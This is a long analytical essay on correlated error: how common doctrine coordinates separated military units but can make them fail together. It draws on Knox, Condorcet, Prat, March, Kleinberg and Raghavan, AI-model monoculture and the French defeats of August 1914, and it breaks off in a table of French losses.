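# Shared Doctrine and Correlated Error: When Common Training Makes Separate Units Fail Together

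## How a common doctrine coordinates separated units and can make them err together

Military doctrine is the set of methods and assumptions that an armed force teaches its units before they fight, so that each can act without fresh orders. Its main use is coordination, since two battalions that cannot reach each other can still help each other if each knows from training what the other is likely to do. But common training can also give both battalions the same wrong idea, and then both fail at the same time and for the same reason. Some historians explain whole defeats this way, including the French defeats of 1914 and 1940, though others dispute this.

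Engineers who build backup systems face a similar problem. The question has recently come up for artificial intelligence too, because companies now run many copies of the same model side by side.

### Why orders are not enough

A commander sees only part of a battle, and messages take time. In *The Role of Doctrine in Naval Warfare*, the American naval officer Dudley Knox (1915) argued that an admiral who tries to direct every move will attack too late to use an opening and defend too late to avoid a blow. Most important decisions fall to subordinates who are far away or in the thick of the fighting, and who must act before any reply could reach them. Knox's example was the battle of Tsushima in 1905, in which Japan destroyed a Russian fleet. The Russian second division needed to fall in behind the first, but its commander did not do so, and the admiral could not order it because he had trouble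 with his signals.

Knox argued against writing instructions in advance for every case because there are too many cases. Instructions that try to cover them all grow too long to remember, and officers under stress forget or misread them. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the Prussian general staff, held that no plan extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. The U.S. Army cites him in its 2019 manual on mission command, the practice of giving subordinates a goal and leaving the means to them. As early as 1905, the Army had a similar rule that orders should omit details if the situation might change before they arrived.

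But if every captain chooses his own way to the goal, each has to guess what the others will choose. Knox therefore wanted officers to know, in a sudden emergency, "what each and every one of them will think and do". An army achieves this by training them in a common doctrine. According to the U.S. Army's *Doctrine Primer* (2019), a common approach lets units "self-synchronize". If all soldiers understand that a change in the main effort also changes who gets artillery support and supplies first, the commander need not spell it out. War on the Rocks, a magazine on military affairs, quotes a letter in which William Sims, the commander of an American destroyer flotilla, told his wife about an attack on the fleet. His boats had only brief instructions, applied the flotilla's doctrine, and all got their attacks in. Knox had drafted that doctrine, so neither man was a neutral witness.

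Knox's essay compares the German and French armies, which had both studied Napoleon but drawn opposite doctrines from him. The Germans spread out to envelop the enemy's flanks and trusted their corps commanders to act alone, while the French, as Knox understood them, kept their force together under tight central control. He concluded that officers who study war separately will arrive at different doctrines, that any one of these might win if every commander held it, and that a mixture would bring confusion. If he was right, much of a doctrine's value comes from everyone holding it, whatever its content, so an army can coordinate as smoothly around a false assumption as around a true one.

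Knox gave this danger little weight. He wanted officers to give up their own views when these conflicted with the reasoned conclusions of the majority, which would also silence an officer who had noticed the majority's mistake. His evidence consists largely of comparisons between armies that had a common doctrine and won (Prussia in 1866 and 1870, Japan in 1904–05) and armies that had none and lost.

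### Two companies out of contact

Suppose two infantry companies, North and South, are advancing on either side of a wooded ridge when their radios fail. Both captains learned at the same school that if heavy firing breaks out across a ridge, they should leave a few men in place and take the rest over to attack the enemy from the side. North runs into the enemy. Its captain digs in and waits, because he knows what South's captain will do when he hears the guns. An hour later South comes over the ridge, although nobody ordered it to.

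*Coherence* is the degree to which separate units' actions fit together without the units communicating at the time. The actions need not be alike. North's and South's actions worked together because North stayed put and South moved.

The school also taught that an enemy who leaves a trench without a fight is beaten and should be chased. On the second day, with the radios still dead, each company comes to an empty trench. This enemy empties trenches on purpose and keeps machine guns aimed at the ground behind them. Both captains order a chase, and both companies run into the guns. The empty trench is a *blind spot*, a kind of situation that a unit's training leads it to misread or mishandle. The two failures are an example of *correlated error*, errors that several units make on the same occasions more often than they would if their errors were independent.

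Suppose the captains of two companies each misjudge the situation one day in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on the same day about once in a hundred days. If the same things mislead them both, this can happen as often as once in ten days, even though neither captain errs more often than before. If a brigade commander sent two companies so that one could rescue the other, neither can do so on the days when both captains are wrong.

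A blind spot can begin as a sound rule. The rule about empty trenches may have worked against the previous enemy. *The Nature of Military Doctrine* (2017), an essay in The Strategy Bridge by the Australian doctrine writer Aaron Jackson, describes a real case of guidance outliving its circumstances, in which American forces tried to apply their 2006 counterinsurgency manual in Afghanistan after it had succeeded in Iraq. An enemy can also learn the rule and build a trap around it. The U.S. Army acknowledges this risk when it warns that using the same tools every time makes operations predictable.

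### Five reasons why units fail together

The brigade's staff now wants to know why both companies fell into the trap on the same day. Doctrine is one possible reason, but there are at least four others. The brigade may have ordered both companies, before the radios failed, to push on that day whatever they found. Both captains may have read in an intelligence summary that the enemy had no machine guns left, which was wrong. Both may have suspected a trap and called for mortar fire, but the shells may all have come from one faulty batch and not exploded. Or South's captain may have seen North's men running forward through a gap in the trees and followed them.

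Reliability engineers call such events common-cause failures. They look for both a cause and a coupling factor, a similarity such as common design or maintenance that exposes all the parts to that cause. Doctrine, orders, information, equipment and imitation couple units in different ways, and each leaves different evidence. Researchers can find that evidence by studying units that shared only one of these factors.

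| What coupled the units | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Shared doctrine | Companies from the same school make the mistake under other commanders and on other days, with no contact between them. Companies from a different school, with the same orders and reports, do not. |
| A shared plan or order | Companies under the order make the mistake whatever their school. Companies from the same school without the order do not. Some captains report that they saw the danger and went on. |
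| Shared false information | Companies that received the false report make the mistake whatever their school, and stop once a true report arrives. |
| Shared equipment | The captains judged the situation correctly and failed anyway. Companies with other equipment come through. |
| Imitation | The mistake passes from one company to those that can see or hear it. Companies out of sight do not make it. |

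A sixth possibility is that the trap would have caught any unit, whatever its training. We can only tell by checking whether the companies from a different school also fell into it, so a study of one army alone is weak evidence about doctrine, however many of its units failed.

History seldom supplies such clean comparisons. Doctrine and plan are especially hard to separate because the staff officers who write a plan usually went to the same schools as the captains who carry it out, so a bad plan may be a product of the doctrine. Cases in which the order left room for choice are useful here. If captains who were free to halt still gave chase, their training is the more likely cause. False information raises a similar problem. Scouts taught that empty trenches mean the enemy has fled will report that, so a false report may come from a wrong sighting or from training that led them to misread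 an accurate one.

Units with different equipment can still fail together, since a change of hardware may leave habits untouched. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission pools failure data for backup diesel generators from several manufacturers. A different design may remove one source of joint failure, but the generators probably still share an environment and maintenance practices. Likewise, giving South a new mortar would not help if both companies had learned to store their shells in the wet.

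People in a network may behave alike because they influence each other, because they became friends when they were already alike, or because some personal trait drives the behaviour directly. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) showed that observational data cannot in general separate these explanations without strong assumptions. Very simple copying can even make a lasting trait look like the cause of a choice with which it has no intrinsic connection. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds another source of confusion, which is that people with ties to each other also tend to live under the same conditions.

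Neighbouring companies in a line usually share a school, a general and the same ground, and they can also see each other. A row of neighbouring failures is therefore weak evidence for any one cause. Records of exactly when each company moved and who could see whom would help a historian more than a longer list of failures.

An experimenter can better distinguish the effects of shared training from those of mutual influence by keeping the units apart. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, written for the Australian research body Gradient Institute, propose this for AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision. They distinguish *monoculture* failures, in which many agents rely on the same model or very similar ones, from conformity failures, in which agents sway each other. To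 test for monoculture, the experimenter gives every agent the same cases, including kinds that none has met before, and checks whether they all get the same ones wrong. To test for conformity, the experimenter records an agent's answer when it works alone, then shows it invented answers from its peers and counts how often it drops a correct answer for a wrong one. These tests are proposals in a guide for organisations, and Reid and colleagues acknowledge their limits. For instance, agents can express the same idea in different words and so look more varied than they are.

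### Written doctrine and what units learned

These comparisons all assume that we know which units shared a doctrine, and a common manual is not enough to show that. Knox quotes General Kuropatkin, who commanded the Russian army in Manchuria against Japan, as saying that troops throughout the army had the same drill books but learned different tactics. According to Kuropatkin, the commander of each military district taught his own views, and the stronger his personality, the less he felt bound by the book. Kuropatkin had lost the war and had reason to blame other people's training, but if he was right, units with the same manual had learned different doctrines.

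Before 1914, the French army staff and the separate directorates of infantry, artillery and other arms issued one regulation after another on training, combat and command, according to Cosson (2014) in *Pre-war Military Planning (France)*. There were also accredited schools and textbooks. Officers still had to reconcile their own convictions with the views of their direct superiors, so what a regiment practised could depend on its colonel as much as on the latest regulation.

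Units can also differ because new doctrine takes time to spread. The U.S. Army estimates that its forces often need one to three years to fully understand a major change in doctrine, and that a change often takes up to five years to reach everyone. It has issued 22 editions of its central operations manual since 1905, about one every five years. At many times, then, some American units have probably been working from the old edition while others used the new one.

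Practice can also come before written doctrine. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Army Rewrites Drone Doctrine Force-Wide as “Drone Dominance” Becomes Priority* reports that in the American army's current work on drones, units receive the equipment first and work out how to use it, and doctrine writers then draw on what the units learned.

Jackson's essay in The Strategy Bridge goes further and treats manuals as a snapshot of part of what an army believes. Teaching syllabuses and preferences in buying weapons can express the same beliefs without any manual. After a defeat, he argues, people blame the written doctrine because they can point to it, and they fail to examine the beliefs behind it. He spent almost seven years drafting such manuals, which may incline him to defend them, but his point holds for anyone who uses regulations as evidence. Manuals record what an army approved, but showing that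 units shared a blind spot requires evidence of what they did, such as how they behaved on manoeuvres, what their instructors corrected, and what orders junior officers wrote without guidance.

### Copies of an AI model

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model does its tasks well. The company that owns the model can load the same parameters onto as many machines as it can afford, and each running instance is a *copy*. Copies receive different inputs and do different work, but they share whatever their training got right or wrong, like an army whose soldiers all learned in one classroom. Reid and colleagues consider the risk of monoculture highest in groups of this kind, which they describe as the usual case because varied agents cost more to build and maintain. In their invented example, five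 agents built from one model check payments for fraud. Criminals find a pattern that the model misreads, all five agents miss it, and the system reports high confidence because they agree.

Copies in one building can usually consult each other, so they have less need of anything like a doctrine. A very large AI spread over long distances could not always do this in time, because no signal travels faster than light and a fast computer can do a great deal of work while a message is on its way. The links between distant sites also have limited capacity, so no site could pass on everything it observes. If an AI system had parts on several continents or planets, then, like Knox's captains, some of them would have to respond to events before the others could answer. Identical training would let each part predict the others unusually well, because it could work out what it would do in their place.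 No AI system yet extends over several planets, and the builders of such a system would not have to train all its parts alike. If they did, every part would have any blind spot left by the training, and a warning from the first part to run into it might reach the others too late.

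## The mathematics of shared error and coordination

A large force can often succeed even if a few units fail, so the harm from a shared blind spot depends on how closely the units' errors coincide and how many units must get things right.

### Majorities of independent units

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the oldest result on this subject, the *jury theorem*, in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses between a right and a wrong answer by majority vote. If the members err independently and all have the same better-than-even chance of being right, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one (leaving aside even-numbered groups, which can tie), and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows.

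Suppose three scouts independently judge whether a village is occupied, and each is right 70% of the time. All three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right about 78% of the time. With eleven scouts, the majority is right about 92% of the time. But if all eleven learned the same signs of an occupied village and always err together, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as one scout.

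The theorem also implies that when each scout is more likely to be wrong than right, adding independent scouts makes a right majority less likely. If each scout is right only 40% of the time, eleven independent scouts produce a right majority only about 25% of the time. Units inside a blind spot are each more likely to be wrong than right, so a commander who tries to settle a doubt by asking more units with the same training may make a wrong answer more likely.

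### The effective number of units

Most groups fall somewhere between full independence and perfect agreement. Statisticians describe the position with a correlation, ρ (rho). Suppose that each of two units errs with probability e, and that both err on the same occasion with probability P. If their errors were independent, P would be e². The correlation is the excess over that figure, scaled so that it reaches 1 when the two always err together:

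ρ = (P − e²) / (e(1 − e))

For the two captains who each misjudge the situation one day in ten, ρ is 0 if both are wrong on one day in 100, one third if both are wrong on one in 25, and 1 if both are wrong on one in ten.

The *effective number of units* is how many independent units would give the same reliability as a group whose errors are correlated. To derive it, score each unit 1 when it errs and 0 when it does not. Each score has the same variance, v, which measures how much it fluctuates from one occasion to the next. The variance of the sum of N scores has two parts. The units' own fluctuations contribute Nv. Each unit also moves together with the N − 1 others, which contributes N(N − 1)ρv. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the group's average score:

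v(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

The average of M independent units has variance v/M. The two are equal when

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

M is the effective number of independent units. If ρ is 0.2, ten units count as 3.6 independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured a ρ of about 0.7 among copies of one AI model. At that value, ten units count as 1.4.

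Adding units helps very little once ρ is large. The formula equals 1/(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N), and as N grows the last term approaches zero, so the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.2 the ceiling is 5, and a hundred units have an effective number of 4.8. At 0.7 the ceiling is about 1.43. Reducing the correlation among ten units from 0.7 to 0.4 raises their effective number to about 2.2, which no number of extra units could achieve at 0.7.

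The formula describes the group's average, and two groups with the same effective number can behave very differently. For example, two forces might each have eleven units, with each unit right 70% of the time. In the first force, all the units act on a single shared report on 19% of days, so they are all right or all wrong together, and on the other days they judge independently. In the second force, the units never influence one another, but half the situations they face are easy and half are hard. Each unit is right 90% of the time in easy situations and 50% of the time in hard ones. (Eckhardt and Lee based their model of common software failure on the idea that some cases are harder for everyone.) In both forces ρ is about 0.19 and the effective number is 3.8.

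A majority of the first force is right about 88% of the time, compared with 75% for the second. But all eleven units of the first force are wrong together on almost 6% of days, compared with about one day in 4,000 for the second. So a commander would prefer the first force if most of the units need to succeed, and the second if at least one needs to survive.

### How many units must succeed

Whether a force should train its units alike depends on the same question. In an invented example, ten units under one doctrine all act suitably in 95% of situations and all fail in the other 5%, their blind spot. Ten units with different methods each act suitably 70% of the time, independently of one another.

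| Units that must act suitably | Uniform force succeeds | Varied force succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 95% | 99.8% |
| 4 of 10 | 95% | 98.9% |
| 5 of 10 | 95% | 95.3% |
| 6 of 10 | 95% | 85.0% |
| 8 of 10 | 95% | 38.3% |
| 10 of 10 | 95% | 2.8% |

If a task needs only three suitable units, such as getting word of an attack back to headquarters, the uniform force fails 5% of the time and the varied one about 0.2%. If it needs eight, as holding a continuous line might, the uniform force still fails 5% of the time, but the varied one fails about 62% of the time. If it needs five, the two forces are about equally likely to fail.

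If the task needs three units, the uniform force does better only when its blind spot covers less than about one situation in 600. If the task needs eight, the uniform force does better until its blind spot covers 62% of situations. A commander who needs nearly every unit to act well can therefore tolerate a large blind spot. These figures assume that situations arise by chance. An enemy who builds traps around the blind spot could raise its share of situations from 5% to 50% or more. This would be harder to do to the varied force, because no single trick would catch all ten units.

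The example also favours the uniform force by making its units individually better, at 95% against 70%. If an army could train ten varied units to act suitably 95% of the time with independent errors, they would succeed about 99% of the time on a task that needed eight units, compared with 95% for the uniform force. The uniform force would do better only on tasks that needed nine units (95% against 91%) or all ten (95% against 60%). So its advantage in the eight-unit case comes from better training, and it would do better still if its units could have the same skill without the shared errors. That may be hard in practice, because an army that teaches several doctrines must write and rehearse each of them, and some will probably be worse than the best one.

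### When it pays to err together

In the table, a unit's action is suitable or unsuitable regardless of what its neighbours do. Coherence also depends on how the units' actions fit together. South's move over the ridge, for example, made sense only because North had stayed put.

The economist Andrea Prat's *How Homogeneous Should a Team Be?* (1998) models a manager who fills several jobs and tells each worker how to respond to what they see. A worker's type, which Prat links to education and background, determines the signal they receive from a given situation, so workers of the same type misread it in the same way. Workers do not communicate between receiving their signals and acting, much like military units without working radios.

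Prat's answer depends on whether the workers' actions are complements or substitutes. They are complements if one worker doing more of something makes it more worthwhile for the others to do more of it, and substitutes if it makes it less worthwhile. Prat proved that when actions are complements, there is always a best team in which everyone is of the same type. When they are substitutes, there is a best team with at least two types, provided that no single type is better than all the rest and that, roughly speaking, the payoff has diminishing returns.

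In one of Prat's examples, a firm has two divisions that each make one component of a product, and it does better if their mistakes are the same. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose customers want 100 products and each division misjudges demand, making 90 components half the time and 110 the other half. If the divisions err together, the firm can assemble either 90 products or 110, but it can sell only 100, so its sales average 95. If they err independently, half the time one makes 90 and the other 110, and the firm can assemble only 90. Its average sales fall to 92.5, although neither division has become less accurate.

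In Prat's opposite case, two researchers looking for a discovery divide their time between two fields, only one of which is promising. Each extra hour in a field adds less than the hour before. If the researchers trained at the same university and misread the signs in the same way, both will spend most of their time in the wrong field, so the team does better to hire from two universities.

Prat's example of a homogeneous organisation is the army. He quotes Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, on a rule that troops should resume their attack as soon as the enemy starts to pull back his guns. If every battalion knows the rule, all of them attack at once. A ruse like the empty trench would also draw them all in. Prat does not discuss this possibility. If the attack can succeed only when everyone joins in, a shared response may still be better than having half the battalions attack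 and half stay put. A shared response is plainly worse for a reserve, whose purpose is to be in good order when the front line is not. Prat's theorem therefore supports common training for an assault better than for the reserve behind it.

Separate units also face different ground and different enemies. Prat modeled this with two offices in different countries, where conditions vary independently but workers of the same type share the same bias. Here too, if the offices' actions are complements, the firm does best to staff both with the same type.

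### March's model of organisational learning

Prat's manager chooses among types whose errors are already fixed, but an army can also correct its doctrine. Whether it does so may depend on how thoroughly it has taught the old one. James March, a Stanford scholar of organisations, built a computer model of this problem in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), which is mainly about how organisations divide their effort between trying new things and refining what they already do.

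In the model, the world consists of 30 facts, each randomly set to 1 or −1. An organisation has 50 members, and each starts with a random belief about every fact, which may be 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion), so at the start the average member knows nothing. The organisation also has a *code*, which stands for its rules, norms and procedures, and in an army would be its doctrine. The code starts with no opinion on any fact.

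Two changes take place in every period:

- Wherever the code holds an opinion that differs from a member's, the member switches to the code's opinion with probability p₁. March calls this *socialization*.
- The program finds the members who are right about more facts than the code is. Where most of this better-informed group disagree with the code, the code may switch to their view. If those who disagree outnumber those who agree by k, the chance that the code stays as it was is (1 − p₂)^k. With p₂ at 0.5 and a margin of three, for instance, that chance is one in eight.

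Members do not learn from one another, and nobody observes the world directly. Beliefs improve only by copying, which spreads false beliefs in the same way as true ones. Eventually every member agrees with the code about every fact, and after that no belief can change, even though some may be false.

March ran each setting 80 times. Slower socialization left the organisation knowing more in the end, especially when the code changed quickly. By far the best results came from a code that learned fast from members who learned slowly, because the code can learn only from members who disagree with it. On average the code is closer to the truth than a member is, so a member who adopts it quickly gains at first, but may also give up a true belief before the code has picked it up.

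A simplified version of the model makes this race easy to follow. Jo (2024), in *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning*, reduced the world to a single fact. Suppose the code has it wrong and only one member has it right. In each period the code adopts the member's belief with probability q, and the member gives it up with probability p. If the code switches first, or both switch in the same period, the truth survives and eventually reaches everyone. If the member switches first, everyone is wrong for good. Jo showed that the truth wins with probability

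q / (p + q − pq)

With q at 0.5, the truth survives 91% of the time if members conform slowly (p = 0.1) and 53% of the time if they conform quickly (p = 0.9), regardless of the organisation's size. Jo also pointed out that fast socialization does harm only when the code is wrong, because it destroys the means of correcting it. When the code is right, everyone just reaches the truth sooner.

March then mixed fast learners (p₁ = 0.9) with slow ones (p₁ = 0.1). The mixed group ended up knowing more than a uniform group with the same average learning speed. Before the group settled, most of the gain came from the slow learners but went to the fast ones. March saw this as a problem, because nobody has an obvious reason to learn slowly while others learn fast. In an army, an officer who is slow to accept doctrine may help improve the next edition but hurt his own career.

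Newcomers can also correct shared errors. March let each member leave with some probability in every period and replaced those who left with recruits who had random beliefs. Recruits knew less than the people they replaced, but when socialization was fast, moderate turnover improved the code because some recruits were right where the code was wrong. Rodan's extension of the model, *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* (2005), likewise found that a low level of turnover reduces the harm done by strong socialization.

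Turnover mattered most when the world changed. March gave each fact a 2% chance of reversing in each period. Without turnover, the code's knowledge rose at first, then fell to the level of chance, because once everyone agreed, nobody was left to notice the changes. With 10% turnover, the code's knowledge stayed at a moderate level. March added that recruits who already resemble the code help much less. An army that picks its instructors from the best pupils of its own schools is recruiting such people.

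Later researchers have reproduced March's main pattern but narrowed the conditions under which it holds. Chanda, Ray and Mckelvey (2018), in *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation*, rebuilt the model from its published description and ran each setting 10,000 times. They too found that slow socialization left the organisation knowing more, but the result reversed when they replaced 15% of each member's starting beliefs with false ones. An organisation of mostly slow learners then got about 17% of the facts right, compared with 35% for one of mostly fast learners. With March's original starting beliefs, both had got above 70%.

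Chanda and colleagues explain that by the end of the second period the code was wrong about 84% of the facts, so even badly informed members counted as better than the code and could shape it. Slow learners also kept losing their true beliefs to it for longer. The reversal came when the members' starting knowledge was about 10% worse than March had assumed. If the model is any guide, leaving room for dissent helps an army whose dissenters are fairly often right, but can hurt one whose officers mostly begin with the same mistake.

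March's article also omits some steps in the program for his model, which Chanda and colleagues found when they obtained the code. They left these steps out of their replication because the steps contradicted March's own assumptions, and this changed the numbers slightly. Chanda and Miller (2019), in *Replicating agent-based models*, examined these disparities in detail and recommended that anyone replicating such a model first rebuild it from the text and only then look at the code.

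Two of the model's assumptions matter more for armies than these discrepancies do. First, the program is given the truth and uses it to identify the members who are closer to it than the code is. An army at peace can't check beliefs this way, and it may promote the wrong dissenters. Second, members of the model gain nothing from acting together when they share the same beliefs. March therefore measured the knowledge lost through fast socialization but left out the coordination that an army gains from it.

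### When everyone adopts the best method

In the ten-unit example, the uniform force loses only when it meets its blind spot. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing a method can also do harm in ordinary conditions. They modelled two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than a human evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the two human evaluators err independently. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the top remaining candidate on its list.

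Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each of two firms does better by using, whatever the other firm does. But if both firms use it, together they hire worse people than if both had used human evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make traffic slower for everyone.

The theorem needs two conditions. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice must still be better, on average, than its second. The other condition is that the firm that hires second does better if the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking.

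The proof begins with an algorithm exactly as accurate as a human evaluator. By the first condition, the firm that hires second would rather use its own ranking. If it shares the algorithm, it always gets the second name on the list its rival has just hired from. If it uses its own ranking, its first choice may still be available.

As the algorithm gradually improves, its greater accuracy at some point exactly makes up for the lost independence. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm then does equally well with the algorithm or a human evaluator. So if both firms use the algorithm, each does exactly as well as a firm that uses a human evaluator against a rival with the algorithm. By the second condition, that firm does worse than one whose rival also uses a human, because the algorithm is better at taking the best candidate first. Both firms would therefore do better if neither used the algorithm.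 If the algorithm improves slightly more, each firm strictly prefers it, but both would still do better if neither used it.

The loss from sharing an algorithm is often small. In one case with three candidates, whose quality varied evenly around zero, and errors that followed a bell curve, Kleinberg and Raghavan found that the shared algorithm lowered the total quality of the hires by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. The loss also arises only while the algorithm is modestly better than the humans, and once it is much better, both firms gain from sharing it.

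The result also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. In the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking, both conditions always hold. In the Plackett–Luce model, another standard one, it makes no difference whether two equally accurate firms share a ranking. With a third kind of error and 15 candidates, the second firm can do better with its rival's ranking than with an independent one. At publication, it was an open question whether the theorem extends to any number of firms.

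Two other assumptions limit what the result shows about doctrine. The first is that the human evaluators err independently, which is doubtful if they all studied at the same business school, as many officers study at the same staff college. The second is that the firms gain nothing by choosing alike, since they cannot both hire the same person. In Prat's terms, their choices are closer to substitutes than to complements. The result therefore applies best to decisions in which units pick different things from a common pool, such as two battalions looking for separate places to cross a river. If both use one staff's ranked list, the second battalion gets that staff's second choice and never learns whether another staff would have preferred a third site.

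Later papers differ on how serious the harm is. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Peng and Garg that a shared algorithm can benefit job applicants on average, because those it favours can choose among several offers. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a tight limit on how much quality a hiring market can lose when each firm follows its own interest, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in markets of the kind it models. In such a market losses add up firm by firm, whereas an army that needs eight of its ten units loses the whole battle when a third unit fails.

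## The French offensive doctrine and the defeats of August 1914

The best-known case of an army whose units failed together is the Battle of the Frontiers, in the first month of the First World War. Between 20 and 23 August 1914, all five French armies attacked near the German and Belgian borders, and the Germans defeated every one of them. The usual explanation is that French officers had all learned the same bad idea, the *offensive à outrance* ("all-out offensive"), and all acted on it at once. Several historians who have compared the French and German armies doubt this, and some doubt that French officers had a common doctrine at all.

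### What French officers learned

In 1870 Prussia and its German allies defeated France in about six weeks, and they later annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine. Sanders (2026), in *The Men Who Brought the Doctrine of the Offensive à Outrance*, an extract from a 1987 study, describes how the French army came to explain that defeat. Captain Georges Gilbert, a graduate of the first class of the army's new staff college, the École de guerre, blamed a defensive state of mind that had let the Germans gain moral superiority. Ferdinand Foch, who would command the Allied armies in 1918, taught this idea at the college from 1894 and later ran the college. He told his students that a battle is a contest between two wills, and that an army loses only when it believes it has lost. By 1914 most of his hundreds of former students commanded divisions or brigades or held senior staff posts.

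Foch also argued that better firearms help the attacker. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) quotes his reasoning. Suppose 2,000 men attack 1,000, and every man fires once a minute. The attackers then fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If every man can fire ten times a minute, the surplus grows to 10,000. The subtraction is correct, but the ratio is still two to one, and the attackers are crossing open ground while the defenders lie behind cover. The attackers also take just as long to cross that ground, so defenders who fire ten times as fast can hit up to ten times as many men before they arrive.

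Elsewhere he was more careful. Foch (1911), in *Des principes de la guerre*, compared armies in the recent African and Asian wars to two blind men feeling for each other, and asked who would recommend entering such a fight massed and without an advance guard. He thought modern weapons made precautions against surprise more necessary than ever. He also taught commanders to hold back a reserve and strike with it where the enemy was weak.

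Louis Loyzeau de Grandmaison, a favourite pupil of Foch's, dropped most of these cautions. In February 1911, as head of the general staff's operations bureau, he gave his fellow staff officers two lectures on security and how large units should enter battle, and he published them as *Deux conférences faites aux officiers de l'État-major de l'armée, février 1911* (1911). Foch had treated security as a matter of advance guards, but Grandmaison held that "imprudence is the best security". He thought a commander needed to know where the enemy was and decide his own course of action, and that the enemy's intentions did not matter. Sanders concedes that Grandmaison could be more moderate, though not in the words that reached most officers.

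The lectures came during a dispute over how to fight Germany. General Victor Michel, who was to command in a war, wanted to guard the Belgian border and put reservists in the front line. The younger staff officers around Grandmaison, nicknamed the "Young Turks", opposed both ideas, and the government dismissed Michel in 1911. It offered his post to General Gallieni, who refused it, and then rejected General Pau because many deputies disliked his ardent Catholicism. It finally appointed Joseph Joffre, an engineer who favoured the attack.

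Joffre thought the army had performed badly in its 1913 manoeuvres and wanted rules that left no room for doubt. The army issued a regulation for large units in October 1913, one for field service in December and one for infantry in April 1914. The new rules forbade passive defence as "doomed to certain defeat". The infantry regulation appeared about fifteen weeks before the war began, and an army usually needs years to absorb new doctrine, so few French captains can have practised much of what the new texts required. If officers shared a belief in attack, they got it mostly from the staff college, lectures and articles, and their own colonels.

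### Why armies preferred to attack

By 1914 machine guns, barbed wire and repeating rifles had made attacking more dangerous, yet armies still preferred it. Snyder (1984), in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984*, argues that attacking served the army's interests as an institution. Staff officers can plan an attack in advance more easily than a defence, which depends on what the enemy does. An attack also leaves diplomats and politicians less to decide, and the promise of a short, cheap war raises the army's standing with the public.

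France also had its own reason to favor the offensive. Republican politicians feared a military coup and wanted conscripts to serve shorter terms. Nearly everyone in the debate agreed that short-service conscripts and reservists could defend, but that only a disciplined professional army could attack. Officers who wanted long service therefore had a motive to insist that France must attack. The dispute became bitter during the Dreyfus affair, in which the army wrongly convicted a Jewish officer of treason. A new war minister, Louis André, then promoted officers for their politics, and parliament cut service to two years in 1905. According to Snyder, the Young Turks responded by reviving Gilbert's ideas, and Joffre got three-year service restored in 1913.

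Cosson links short service to the attack in a nearly opposite way. Officers with only two years to train conscripts found the more modern methods, which relied on each soldier's initiative, complicated and threatening to their authority. The all-out offensive had simple tactics they could teach quickly. Both explanations can be true, since an officer could argue for long service in public while drilling his two-year conscripts in the simplest method he knew.

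Cosson also names two diplomatic reasons for attacking, neither of which required a false belief about firepower. France would not enter Belgium first, for fear of losing British support, so it had to either wait for Germany to move or attack on the difficult ground of Lorraine. It had also pressed Russia, its ally, to attack Germany from the east at the same time, which it could hardly do without attacking too.

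Van Evera found the same faith in the offensive all over Europe. The British general R.C.B. Haking was as certain that attackers would win as he was that the sun existed. Some Belgian officers wanted their small country to attack Germany. Snyder suggests that armies took such ideas from one another, because their staffs read the same books and copied the armies they admired. If so, the armies of 1914 cannot be treated as independent tests of different doctrines.

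The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 might have led the French army to correct its offensive doctrine. French observers in Manchuria wrote in detail about trenches, machine guns and waves of Japanese infantry dying in barbed wire. But because Japan had attacked and won, Grandmaison concluded that its offensive spirit was the main reason for its victory, and teachers at the staff college concluded that the more aggressive side would also win the next war. They drew a rule about how a battalion should cross a field from the outcome of a whole campaign.

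### Four days on the frontier

The defeats began in Lorraine on 20 August, when the Germans beat Noël de Castelnau's Second Army at Morhange and Auguste Dubail's First Army at Sarrebourg. On the 21st, Charles Lanrezac's Fifth Army ran into one German army near Charleroi in Belgium, and a second then attacked its flank. The fighting there continued on the 22nd, when the Third and Fourth Armies advanced into the wooded hills of the Ardennes and met two German armies in thick mist. After losing in the Ardennes, the French pulled back about 25 kilometres and stopped attacking anywhere on the front.

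Published figures for the French losses look contradictory, largely because they measure different things. Sanders and the French military magazine *Le Casoar* (2025) give about 27,000 killed on 22 August alone. Beckett (2018), in *Reviews*, gives the same number for French "casualties" in the Ardennes, though that word normally includes the wounded and prisoners. Theatrum Belli's *Août 1914*, an article based on Castelnau's private papers, gives 200,000 men out of action in all five armies over the four days. Goya (2014), in *L'armée française et la révolution militaire de la Première Guerre mondiale*, counts only the dead, but over a longer period.

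| French losses | Who is counted | When and where | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 7,000 | Killed | 22 August, Rossignol | Theatrum Belli |
| About 27,000 | Killed | 22 August, all fronts | Sanders, Le Casoar |
| 27,000 | "Casualties" | The Ardennes | Beckett |
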